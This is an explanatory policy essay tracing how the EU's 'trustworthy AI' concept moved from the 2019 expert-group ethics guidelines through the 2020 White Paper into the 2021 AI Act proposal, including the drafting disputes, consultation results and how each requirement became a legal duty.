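# How "trustworthy AI" moved from EU ethics guidelines into the AI Act

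## The 2019 ethics guidelines and the promise of a law

"Trustworthy AI" is the European Union's term for artificial intelligence that deserves the confidence of the people who use it or are affected by its decisions. The phrase became prominent in EU policy through a set of voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, then issued a policy paper in 2020 and a legislative proposal in 2021. The phrase now appears in the first article of the AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024.

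EU documents often conflate trust with trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude that people hold towards a system or an institution, and trustworthiness is the quality that would justify that attitude. People can trust a bad system, so a policy can raise trust without making anything more trustworthy.

### The expert group and its task

In April 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. In June it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), an independent body of 52 people from universities, companies, trade unions, consumer organisations and other parts of civil society.

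The group had to write a set of ethics guidelines for people who develop, deploy or use AI, and a separate set of policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and member states. Advice on new binding rules belonged in the recommendations. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the fullest account of the work. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, coordinated the group at the Commission but was not one of its 52 members.

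The AI HLEG had only six months to write a draft and three more to finish the final text. Smuha compares the group with another Commission group that also had nine months, but only nine members. The AI HLEG published its draft on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments in an open consultation, and released the final guidelines on 8 April 2019.

### What the guidelines contain

According to the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. It complies with all applicable laws and respects ethical principles and values. It is robust both technically and in its social setting, because even a system built with good intentions can do harm.

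The text then moves from the abstract to the concrete. Its first chapter draws on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and on international human rights law to arrive at four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means roughly that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision. The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements. The summaries in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) and in its policy statement of the same day give a fair idea of what each one asks for:

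- Human agency and oversight: people should be able to supervise a system, and the less they can do so, the more testing it needs beforehand.
- Technical robustness and safety: a system should withstand attacks, give accurate and reproducible results, and have a fall-back plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: people should control the data about them, and developers should deal with errors and biases in a data set before they train a system on it.
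- Transparency: developers should document their data and log the system's decisions, and users should know that they are dealing with a machine.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should guard against unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities and consult those whom it affects.
- Societal and environmental well-being: developers should consider what a system does to the environment, to future generations and to democratic processes such as elections.
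- Accountability: auditors should be able to examine a system, and anyone whom it harms unjustly should have a way to obtain redress.

The third chapter is an assessment list, a set of questions practitioners can ask about their own systems. It was the least finished part. The group had hoped to test the list on a few real uses before publication but ran out of time, so it proposed a public trial afterwards.

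The seven requirements took their final form late. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had five principles and ten requirements. Transparency kept its name in the final list, and the other nine carried over fairly easily, some of them merged (safety with robustness, for instance, and privacy with data governance). Only societal and environmental well-being had no counterpart among the draft's ten requirements.

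Another late change, which matters more for the later law, made "lawful" a separate component of trustworthy AI. The draft had only two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and it put compliance with the law under the ethical one, alongside principles and values. Many commenters objected that this confused ethics with law and, at worst, suggested that a company could offer good ethics in place of legal compliance. The group set up a small "legal task force" to go through the text and remove that risk.

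The group treated lawfulness as a separate component of trustworthy AI and largely set it aside. The guidelines give advice on ethical and robust AI and assume compliance with existing law. They also state that they are not meant to replace or deter present or future regulation.

The seven requirements describe what a responsible developer does beyond any legal duties. The guidelines do not state them as duties that a court or an inspector could enforce, with a named person who must comply and a penalty for failing to. They also do not show how much of each requirement EU law already covered. A legislator who wanted to use the list would have to draft the enforceable duties and compare each requirement with existing law. Any part of a requirement that became binding would move from the "ethical" component to the "lawful" one, and the rest would stay voluntary.

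### The dispute over the drafting

Within a day of the guidelines' publication, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the 52 experts who worked on them, attacked them in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. *Ethics washing made in Europe* called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best text in the world on the subject. According to Times Higher Education, he had explained to university leaders that same month that "ethics washing" meant cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation.

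Metzinger objected partly to the phrase itself, calling trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in the extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published in English. He argues that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that robust AI will make an unethical company or government better at behaving unethically. Commenters on the draft had raised a similar point about machines and trust. The final guidelines therefore apply "trustworthy" to the whole context of a system, including the people and organisations that build and run it. This answers the conceptual objection reasonably well but not the practical one, since a voluntary text does little to constrain an organisation that does not care to follow it.

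The rest of the complaint was about who had shaped the text. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members of the group, counted 23 of the 52 members as coming from companies, including Google, Nokia, Airbus and IBM. Lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26, half the group. Four members were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the group too industry-dominated and pointed out that it had no academic expert on data protection.

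Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. After several workshops they had a list that included:

- research on autonomous weapons
- the scoring of citizens by the state
- automatic identification of people by their faces
- AI systems that conceal what they are

According to Klöver and Fanta, industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document, and it was. The final text discusses several of these uses as "critical concerns" but does not forbid them. Metzinger concluded that no non-negotiable principles remained.

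That goes slightly too far. As Smuha points out, the final guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and not to be balanced against others. Under the guidelines, a system "should not proceed in that form" if its developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. But this leaves the judgement to the developers, which a list of banned uses would not have done, so Metzinger's argument is stronger on the substance of the red lines.

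Smuha's main defence is that the group had to adopt the guidelines by consensus, so no single interest could impose its views. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but none did, including Metzinger. The signatures are some evidence of support, although the document's first page warns that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it. Consensus is still a weaker defence than it appears, because the same rule lets industry, or anyone else, block a text, and it tends to remove provisions such as a list of prohibitions.

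Industry was not behind every deletion. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes independent of human control or develops consciousness. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The section was reduced to a footnote. Smuha recalls that the argument over these risks ran into the last hour of the last meeting, and that members often did not take sides according to the interests they represented. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on material left out of the final version, shared Metzinger's disappointment.

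Smuha answers the charge of delay by arguing that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, that expert groups have no power to make binding rules, and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new legislation. In her view, critics who fault an ethics text for not being a law are confusing ethics with law, which is what they accuse others of doing. Her reply clears the group of blame for the status of its text, but is less relevant to whether the Commission should have started with ethics at all. There was also some delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines in time. They add that this suited Digitaleurope, the technology industry's lobbying association, which saw little need for stricter laws.

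If the guidelines were meant to keep regulation away for good, they quickly failed. Metzinger wrote in April 2019 that only the next Commission could realistically set convincing red lines. In a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, he called the basic European idea exactly right.

### From voluntary guidelines to a pledge

The European Commission responded to the guidelines on the day they came out with *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy statement called a Communication and numbered COM(2019) 168. In it, the Commission supported the seven requirements and encouraged companies and public bodies to apply them. It noted that the guidelines created no new legal obligations, and it undertook only to evaluate the results of a trial and "propose any next steps". It also openly acknowledged a commercial motive, saying that ethical AI would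 help public acceptance and give European companies a brand to sell.

Smuha notes that the Commission has around 700 active expert groups and that their reports rarely become the subject of a Communication, which needs the agreement of every commissioner's office and every department. The Communication on the guidelines meant that the Commission as a whole now endorsed the seven requirements, which had previously been only the opinion of 52 outside experts.

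The group's second document, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, followed on 26 June 2019. Pachl and the head of Digitaleurope, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, shared responsibility for drafting it, though they were unlikely to agree easily. Many of its 33 recommendations dealt with growth and competitiveness, but the group also called for regulation in proportion to risk and for a survey of the EU laws that already applied to AI. For systems that could significantly affect people's lives, it asked policymakers to consider making traceability, auditability and oversight before a system goes into use mandatory. These measures came directly from the guidelines' requirements, so the group itself was suggesting that some of its ethics guidelines should become law.

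The digital rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the expert group, thought this still too weak. Its *More big words on AI but where are the actions* asked for concrete policies instead of the promotion of "so-called" trustworthy AI.

Three weeks later, Ursula von der Leyen (2019) set out her programme as candidate for President of the Commission in *A Union that strives for more*. She promised to "put forward legislation" on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office, as quoted in Legalbrief Today's *New Europe boss puts focus on AI*. The European Parliament elected her on 16 July. Until then the Commission had spoken of guidance, feedback and possible next steps, but its incoming president had now committed it to proposing a law before anyone had decided what the law should contain.

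Meanwhile, the trial of the assessment list ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and gathered opinions through an online survey, in-depth interviews and an open internet forum. More than 350 organisations tested the list and sent feedback, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and the results pointed to gaps in existing law. The group published a revised list for self-assessment in July 2020, and its use remained voluntary.

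Von der Leyen's Commission took office on the day the trial closed, which put her deadline in early March 2020. The Commission had about three months to digest the feedback and write a law for a technology used in almost every sector, and in that time it produced a White Paper instead.

### How the EU makes a law

A White Paper has no legal force. The Commission uses it to set out policy options and invite governments, companies, researchers and the public to respond. If the Commission decides to go ahead, it drafts a proposal containing the full text of the planned law. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws.

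The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected by EU citizens, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Each works out its own position, often with hundreds of amendments, and their negotiators then meet, with the Commission present, to agree on a single text in meetings called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must both approve this text before it can become law, and it may differ a good deal from the Commission's original proposal. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national legislation to carry it out.

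An EU law has two main parts. The recitals come first and give the reasons for the law in numbered paragraphs. The articles follow and set out who must do what, by when, and what happens if they do not. Recitals can guide a court in reading an article, but they create no obligations of their own.

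## The February 2020 White Paper and its "ecosystem of trust"

The European Commission published its White Paper on AI, COM(2020) 65, on 19 February 2020, within Ursula von der Leyen's first 100 days as Commission President. Its two main parts are an "ecosystem of excellence", which is a set of measures on research, investment, skills and adoption, and an "ecosystem of trust", which is a planned regulatory framework for AI. The second part is the first official outline of what became the AI Act. The paper does not cover military uses of AI.

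### The argument from trust to uptake

The White Paper's case for regulation starts from two worries. Citizens fear being powerless to defend their rights and safety against automated decisions whose workings they cannot see, and companies are unsure what the law requires of them. The Commission asserts that lack of trust is "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", alongside shortages of investment and skills. It argues that a clear European framework would speed up uptake by building trust among consumers and businesses.

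This argument holds only if distrust is keeping people and companies from using AI and a law can reduce that distrust. The Commission cited no study for either claim. It also shifted from trustworthiness, which the introduction describes as the prerequisite for uptake, to trust, which is what matters in the chapter on regulation.

The Commission also had reasons for a law that did not depend on this argument. It called the ecosystem of trust a policy objective in itself, so the case for protecting people's rights would hold even if uptake never rose. It also worried that national rules would split the EU's single market. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules to a complete ban. Denmark had launched the prototype of a data ethics seal, and Malta had a voluntary certification system.

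The White Paper also pointed to gaps in existing law. EU product safety rules mostly dealt with risks present when a product went on sale, so they were less suited to software that later changed through updates or learning. The general safety rules covered products but not services, and it was unclear whether they covered stand-alone software. Someone hurt by a driverless car might struggle to prove that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the accident.

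According to the European Commission, feedback from the trial of the 2019 assessment list showed that existing law already reflected a number of the seven requirements, but in many economic sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. This was probably the trial's most useful result, because it showed legislators where new duties would add something. But the feedback came from organisations trying out a voluntary checklist, so it cannot replace a sector-by-sector study of the law. The Commission concluded only that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed".

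### The ecosystem of excellence

The spending half of the plan aimed to attract more than €20 billion of investment in AI in the EU every year over the next decade, from public and private sources together. For comparison, the White Paper puts investment in Europe in 2016 at about €3.2 billion, against €12.1 billion in North America. It lists six actions:

- revise the existing plan for coordinating national AI policies by the end of 2020
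- help set up centres for research excellence and for testing AI
- support networks of universities that would offer leading master's programmes in AI
- make sure each member state has at least one advice centre for smaller companies that specialises in AI, and start a €100 million investment scheme
- form a new partnership with industry on AI, data and robotics
- open talks with healthcare providers, rural administrations and public service operators, leading to an "Adopt AI programme" for public purchasing

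The White Paper's two halves are in slight tension. The Commission wanted hospitals, transport services and utilities to "rapidly begin to deploy" AI, while the regulatory half lists healthcare, transport and energy as examples of sectors where significant risks can be expected. The two aims are compatible, but the public bodies under most pressure to adopt AI would also be among the first to face the new rules.

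### Which systems the law would cover

The 2019 guidelines were meant for all kinds of AI, but the Commission proposed binding duties only for high-risk applications. To count as high-risk, an application would have to meet two conditions.

The first condition is that the system is used in a sector where significant risks are likely. The law would contain an exhaustive list of these sectors, such as healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, and the EU would review it periodically. Under the second condition, a system in a listed sector would count as high-risk only if its use was likely to create significant risks, such as injury, death or legal effects on someone's rights. The White Paper gives the example of a hospital's appointment system. Healthcare may well be on the list, but a fault in the scheduling software would not normally justify legislation.

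The Commission also described exceptional uses of AI that would count as high-risk in any sector. These were recruitment and other situations that affect workers' rights, remote biometric identification, and other intrusive surveillance technologies. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance in a public place by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Commission was also open to adding uses that affect consumer rights.

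These exceptions suggest that the sector condition was less useful for identifying high-risk systems than it seemed to be. Hiring happens in every industry, so a list of sectors could never capture it. Credit poses a similar problem, because banking is not among the Commission's examples of high-risk sectors, yet the White Paper uses a refused credit card application to illustrate human oversight of high-risk systems. Listing the uses directly makes more sense the more exceptions of this kind a law needs.

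Godinho, Flores and Marques, three law professors at Lusófona University of Porto, raised a different objection to the test. Their *Consultation on The White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* called it "neither adequate nor sufficient" for machine learning, because a system might adapt itself to escape its risk category. This is not very convincing, since the categories depend on where people use a system and what for, and learning changes neither. It is a stronger objection to a one-off check before sale, because a system that passes may behave differently a year later.

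### What the six types of requirement keep from the guidelines

For high-risk systems, the European Commission set out six types of requirement, which it said took the 2019 guidelines into account:

- Training data: data sets should be broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to prevent unlawful discrimination.
- Record-keeping: developers should keep records of the data and of their programming and training methods, and in some cases the data sets themselves, so that inspectors can trace a bad decision back to its source.
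- Information: whoever deploys a system should know its purpose, its limits and its expected accuracy, and citizens should know when they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.
- Robustness and accuracy: results should be reproducible, and a system should cope with errors and withstand attacks.
- Human oversight: the form would depend on the use. A person might have to approve a refusal of social security benefits before it takes effect, while review afterwards could be enough for a credit card. A driverless car might need a stop button.
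- Specific rules for particular applications, such as remote biometric identification.

Most of these are recognisable from the seven requirements of 2019, but the fit is far from exact.

| 2019 requirement | Counterpart among the six types | What drops out or narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Human autonomy is a reason for oversight, with no separate duty |
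| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Very little |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data, record-keeping | Privacy stays mostly with existing data protection law |
| Transparency | Record-keeping, information | No duty to explain a particular decision to the person it affects |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Representative training data | Accessibility and consultation of affected people; "unfair bias" shrinks to unlawful discrimination |
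| Societal and environmental well-being | None | The whole requirement |
| Accountability | Record-keeping | Redress, which moves to the separate discussion of enforcement and liability |

The requirements that survived best were those an engineer can document or an inspector can check. Societal and environmental well-being moved to the White Paper's other half, on the "ecosystem of excellence", where the Commission suggested that the plan for coordinating national policies "could" address it. That half also included the guidelines' assessment list, as a possible curriculum for training developers.

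The White Paper also addressed remote biometric identification, which is not one of the seven requirements. A related practice, the automatic identification of people by their faces, was on the list of red lines that the expert group discarded. The Commission noted that EU data protection law already prohibits such processing in principle, with exceptions. It did not propose a ban, but left one possible by promising a broad European debate on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify remote biometric identification in public places.

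Unlike the guidelines, the White Paper also sets out who would have to comply. Each duty would fall on whoever is best placed to address the risk, so a developer would be responsible for a system's design and a deployer for some of what happens when it is used. The duties would apply to anyone supplying AI products or services in the EU, wherever they are based.

### Checks before sale and a voluntary label

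A high-risk system would have to pass a conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Many products on the EU market already go through one, and the Commission wanted to use the existing procedures for AI where it could. Assessors might test a system, inspect its algorithms and examine the data used to develop it. "Notified bodies", organisations that member states designate for such checks, could carry out the assessments. If a system failed because of its training data, the developer might have to retrain it in the EU.

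The Commission accepted that an advance check is a poor way to verify duties to inform people, and that systems that keep learning may need repeated assessments. National authorities would therefore continue to monitor systems already on the market. This partly addresses the concern about systems that keep learning, but its success depends heavily on the authorities' skill and budgets.

The Commission suggested a voluntary label for AI applications that were not high-risk. A company could choose to follow the mandatory requirements for high-risk AI, or a similar set written for the label, and receive a quality label for its application. The requirements would bind any company that used the label. The idea was that users would recognise labelled products as trustworthy and buy more of them.

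The label is the simplest form of the trust argument, since it would have worked only by giving buyers a signal. It would also have applied to the systems for which people least need reassurance. People who distrust AI are probably thinking far more of medical diagnoses or job applications than of film recommendations.

### What the consultation found

The European Commission invited comments on the plan from 19 February to 14 June 2020, after extending the original deadline by nearly four weeks. An online survey covered the measures for excellence, the options for regulation, and safety and liability.

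The Commission's breakdown of the replies covers 1,215 contributions: 406 from citizens, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society organisations, 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others. *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper* (Wahl, 2020) puts the total at more than 1,250.

On the main question, 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework for AI, and 33% thought existing legislation might need changes to close gaps. Only 3% considered current law fully sufficient. The rest had another opinion or none. So three quarters thought the law did or might need to change, but there was no majority for a new law specifically on AI. Support for new legislation was somewhat higher among academic institutions, at 48%.

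Respondents were more divided about the risk-based approach. According to Wahl, 42.5% wanted to limit new mandatory requirements to high-risk applications and 30.6% were sceptical of such a limit. Support for the voluntary label was 50.5%, with 34% against. Respondents agreed more on liability, with 60.7% in favour of revising the EU's Product Liability Directive to cover risks from certain AI applications. The directive makes producers pay for damage from defective products.

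Ninety percent of respondents feared violations of fundamental rights. The spending measures were also popular, and Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI* reports that respondents rated skills the most important of them. All of these figures come from people and organisations who chose to answer a long questionnaire on AI policy. They are a fair guide to what interested parties wanted, but they don't show how much the European public trusted AI or whether a law would have changed that.

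### Does trust drive uptake?

The best evidence from the time is a survey that the Commission ordered. *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence* (Kazakova, Dunne and colleagues, 2020) reports on telephone interviews with 9,640 enterprises with five or more employees in the 27 EU countries, Norway, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The interviews ran from January to March 2020, so the White Paper came out before the results were available.

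Of these companies, 42% used at least one AI technology, 18% planned to within two years, and 40% neither used AI nor planned to. Kazakova and colleagues found that the biggest barriers were internal: 57% had difficulty hiring people with the right skills, 52% cited the cost of adoption and 49% the cost of adapting their processes. The main external barriers were liability for potential damage (33%), data standardisation (33%) and regulatory obstacles (29%).

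The survey also found that 65% of companies saw a lack of trust among citizens as an obstacle, but only 26% to 28%, depending on company size, called it a major one. It ranked well behind skills and money, so calling it "a main factor" somewhat overstates its importance.

The survey gives somewhat more support to the Commission's argument about legal certainty, since a third of companies saw liability as a major obstacle. Even here, the answers are hard to interpret. A company could have agreed with the item on the "need for new laws or regulation" because it wanted clearer rules or because it worried about having to follow new ones.

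Answers like these also do not prove that trust causes uptake. The trust question asked companies about citizens' views rather than asking citizens directly, and a company that has no use for AI may find public distrust a convenient explanation. To show causation, researchers would need to find out whether companies or consumers with more trust go on to use more AI, and rule out the possibility that people trust AI because they have used it.

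Distrust can stop a product. In June 2020, after claims that facial recognition systems were discriminatory, IBM stopped developing and selling them, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. This fits the Commission's first causal link, although the suppliers withdrew because of public pressure rather than because customers lost confidence. Distrust is also sometimes justified, and if a system does discriminate, the system itself should be fixed.

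In other sectors, trust is one of several barriers to adopting AI. Uptake in European healthcare, for example, has remained limited and uneven. The barriers there include poor access to good data, incompatible infrastructure, a shortage of skills and limited trust among health professionals.

There was even less evidence for the second link, from law to trust. In a 2019 survey of 2,648 people in the Nordic countries by the software company Tieto, 77% said that companies developing AI should be bound by ethical guidelines and regulation, but people who want a law won't necessarily trust AI more once they have one. In a 2020 survey of consumers in nine EU countries by BEUC, around 56% had low trust in the authorities' ability to control AI. A new law might do little to increase these people's trust in AI until they saw it enforced. All of this evidence predates the AI Act, so none of it can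 show how the law affected trust or use.

Regulation can also affect uptake in ways unrelated to trust. In a 2020 survey of 500 companies by TÜV, the German technical inspection association, 87% favoured a risk-based approach to regulating AI, but 54% thought that regulating AI inhibits innovation. TÜV's members make their living from inspection and certification, so the survey is unlikely to be biased against rules. Conformity assessments, documentation and repeated checks cost money, and in the Commission's own survey nearly twice as many companies named the cost of adoption as a key barrier as named citizens' distrust. A law could raise trust and still slow uptake if complying with it cost companies more than the extra trust was worth to them.

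## The 2021 proposal: from ethical requirements to product rules

In October 2020, while the Commission was preparing its law, two other EU institutions told it what they wanted. One was the European Council, which brings together the member states' heads of state or government and is separate from the Council of ministers that adopts laws with Parliament. The European Council declared at its meeting on 1 and 2 October that the EU needed to be a global leader in "secure, trustworthy and ethical" AI (European Council, 2020). It asked the Commission for ways to increase investment, better coordination between research centres, and a clear, objective definition of high-risk AI systems. It did not define "trustworthy" or say what duties should follow from it.

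Parliament was much more specific, attaching its own draft regulation on ethical principles for AI and robotics to resolution 2020/2012(INL), which it adopted on 20 October by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. The official summary of the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) lists the principles Parliament wanted in the law, including safeguards against bias, a right to redress, gender equality and environmental sustainability. An independent public body in each country would assess high-risk technologies and issue a "European certificate of ethical compliance" to those that passed.

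The European Parliament's legal affairs committee had explained why in a report earlier that month. It called the expert group's principles a good starting point but said they could not ensure that developers and users act fairly. In its view, ethical principles work only when they are also law and someone is responsible for checking compliance.

### A law about products

The European Commission published its proposal, *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021. The Commission took Parliament's resolution into account but wrote a different kind of law. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power over ethics. The proposal therefore rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the single market.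 Only its limits on police use of biometric identification rest on the treaty's data protection article.

The proposal followed the EU's system for regulating goods such as toys, machinery and medical devices. Under that system, the law sets general requirements, and technical standards fill in the detail. The manufacturer shows that its product complies, attaches the CE mark and can then sell it throughout the EU. National authorities watch the market and can act against products found to be dangerous. The proposal gave the manufacturer's role to the "provider", which develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

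The proposal has four groups of rules:

- Prohibitions cover AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits the vulnerabilities of children or people with disabilities, where this is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. They also cover some social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places.
- High-risk systems must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses them.
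- Transparency duties apply to chatbots, deepfakes and systems that read people's emotions or sort them into categories from biometric data, whether or not the system is high-risk.
- Voluntary codes of conduct are for everything else.

The 2021 proposal brings back, in narrower form, three of the red lines that the expert group had dropped in 2019. It bans public authorities from scoring citizens only if the score leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the context in which the data arose. Police may still use live facial recognition to look for specific victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious cases. They need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, normally in advance, and a national law that allows the practice. AI that conceals what it is falls under the transparency duties. Autonomous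 weapons, the other item on the old list, are not covered because the proposal excludes purely military systems.

### A new risk test, and no label

The White Paper had asked whether a system belonged to a risky sector and then whether its use was risky. The proposal replaces this with two separate routes into the high-risk category. A system qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent check under EU product law. It also qualifies if its use appears on a list in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

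- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The list explicitly names recruitment and credit scoring, which had fitted badly into the White Paper's test. It also largely provides the clear definition that the European Council had asked for, since a company can check whether its product is listed.

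The Commission may add a use to the high-risk list by itself only if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Adding a dangerous use outside those areas would require new legislation. In assessing risk, the Commission must consider, among other things, how far people depend on the result, how vulnerable they are and how easily the result can be reversed.

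The 2021 proposal dropped the voluntary label, although half of the respondents to the 2020 consultation had supported it and the parliamentary committee had also asked for criteria to label AI. The Commission considered a labelling scheme as the lightest of its options, but chose mandatory rules for high-risk systems and codes of conduct that providers can write themselves for the rest.

The proposal requires high-risk systems to carry the CE mark, which is in a sense a label. But the mark certifies compliance with the law, and for most of the uses in Annex III, providers award it to their own systems.

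### Where the seven requirements went

The European Commission said that its requirements for high-risk AI were derived from the 2019 guidelines and were already normal practice for many diligent companies. The table shows how much of each guideline requirement reached the binding text.

| 2019 requirement | Place in the proposal | What became a duty | What narrowed or stayed voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
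| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 | People must be able to monitor, override and stop a high-risk system | Human autonomy has no general protection beyond the bans on manipulation |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Risk management, testing, accuracy, resilience and cybersecurity | A fall-back plan is only one possible way to comply |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 | Quality controls on training, validation and testing data | Privacy stays mostly with existing data protection law |
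| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13 and 52 | Documentation, logs, instructions, and notices for chatbots and deepfakes | No duty to explain a decision to the person it affects |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10; codes of conduct | Representative data and a check for bias | Accessibility, consultation and diverse development teams are voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Codes of conduct | None | Environmental sustainability is voluntary; there is no general duty to society |
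| Accountability | Articles 11, 12, 17 and 43 | Records, assigned responsibilities and a conformity assessment | Redress depends on other laws |

The duties in Articles 9 to 15 apply only to high-risk systems, as the White Paper had planned. The Commission added risk management, which was not among the six types of requirement in 2020, and put it first. Providers have to identify a system's risks, reduce them as far as possible through design, and repeat this process throughout the system's life.

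Turning a principle into a legal duty could also make it too strict to meet. Article 10 requires data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", but hardly any large data set is free of errors. The corresponding recital sets a more realistic standard, that data be good enough for the system's purpose, but a recital cannot override an article.

### From guideline to duty: ranking job applicants

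Suppose a company sells employers software that ranks job applicants. Under the 2019 guidelines, the company would ask whether its data were biased, whether recruiters could overrule the ranking, and whether rejected applicants could complain. It would break no rule by ignoring these questions, unless the software violated an existing law such as the ban on discrimination.

Under the proposal, recruitment software is high-risk because it can affect people's careers and repeat old patterns of discrimination. Before selling it, the company would have to:

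1. Identify the risks, including those of foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter who never reads past the top ten names, and test the software against thresholds set beforehand.
2. Examine the data for bias. If the software learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men, the company has to find this and deal with it. It may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
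3. Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs.
4. Give the employer instructions that state how accurate the software is and how it performs for the groups of people on whom the employer will use it.
5. Design the software so that a recruiter can disregard the ranking, and guard against the tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends.
6. Carry out the conformity assessment itself, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the software in a public EU database.

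The employer has duties as well. It must follow the instructions, monitor the software and keep any logs it controls. If it has reason to think the software endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the software and tell the provider.

The applicant gets much less. The proposal treats the employer as the "user", so the employer receives the information meant for users. Article 52 would entitle the applicant to know that a chatbot conducted the interview, but not that software ranked the application afterwards. An applicant who suspects discrimination would have to rely on existing equality or data protection law. The proposal helps indirectly, because equality bodies could request the provider's documentation, which may well make it possible to prove a case.

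The same company might sell similar software to a streaming service to rank films. The mathematics could be nearly identical, but this intended purpose is not on the list, so none of the six steps would be compulsory. The company could sign a code of conduct and follow them voluntarily. General consumer and data protection law would still apply.

### Where the word "trustworthy" appears

The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's proposal uses "trustworthy" more freely than the recitals do. It presents the law as "a legal framework for trustworthy AI" and calls the duties for high-risk systems "requirements for trustworthy AI". Among the recitals, recital 5 repeats the European Council's phrase, recital 62 justifies conformity assessment as a means to a high level of trustworthiness, and recital 81 suggests that codes of conduct may lead to a larger uptake of trustworthy AI.

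Recital 1 of the proposal states that the law's purpose is to improve the functioning of the internal market, and lists health, safety and fundamental rights as public interests that the law also pursues. It does not use the word "trustworthy". Amendments in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) later added the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI to that recital.

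Articles 1 to 52 mention trustworthiness only once, in Article 5, which restricts systems that authorities use to rate the "trustworthiness" of individuals. Inspectors of high-risk AI check the data, logs, documentation and other things the articles name, but no provision requires them to decide whether a system is trustworthy. A system that meets the requirements in those articles is trustworthy in the Commission's sense.

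### Is the proposal "legally trustworthy"?

Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the expert group, assessed the proposal with colleagues at the University of Birmingham in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021). They argue that AI can be legally trustworthy only if the law protects fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy. They welcome the proposal's aims but conclude that it protects none of the three adequately.

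Critics object that the proposal treats fundamental rights too much like product hazards. These rights have a special legal status, and anyone who interferes with one must show that the interference is necessary and proportionate. A provider who reduces the risk of unequal treatment to a tolerable level has not shown that. The proposal applies such a test to live biometric identification by police, where a judge or independent authority must weigh the need against the intrusion. For recruitment software, it relies only on the provider's own risk management.

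On the rule of law, Smuha and colleagues argue that the proposal does not provide an effective framework for enforcing rights and duties. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems would check their own compliance. The memorandum presents remote biometric identification as the exception, but Article 43 would let providers of these systems choose an internal check too if they had applied harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and providers who follow them are presumed to comply once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standards. People affected by a system would also have no right of their own to complain under the law.

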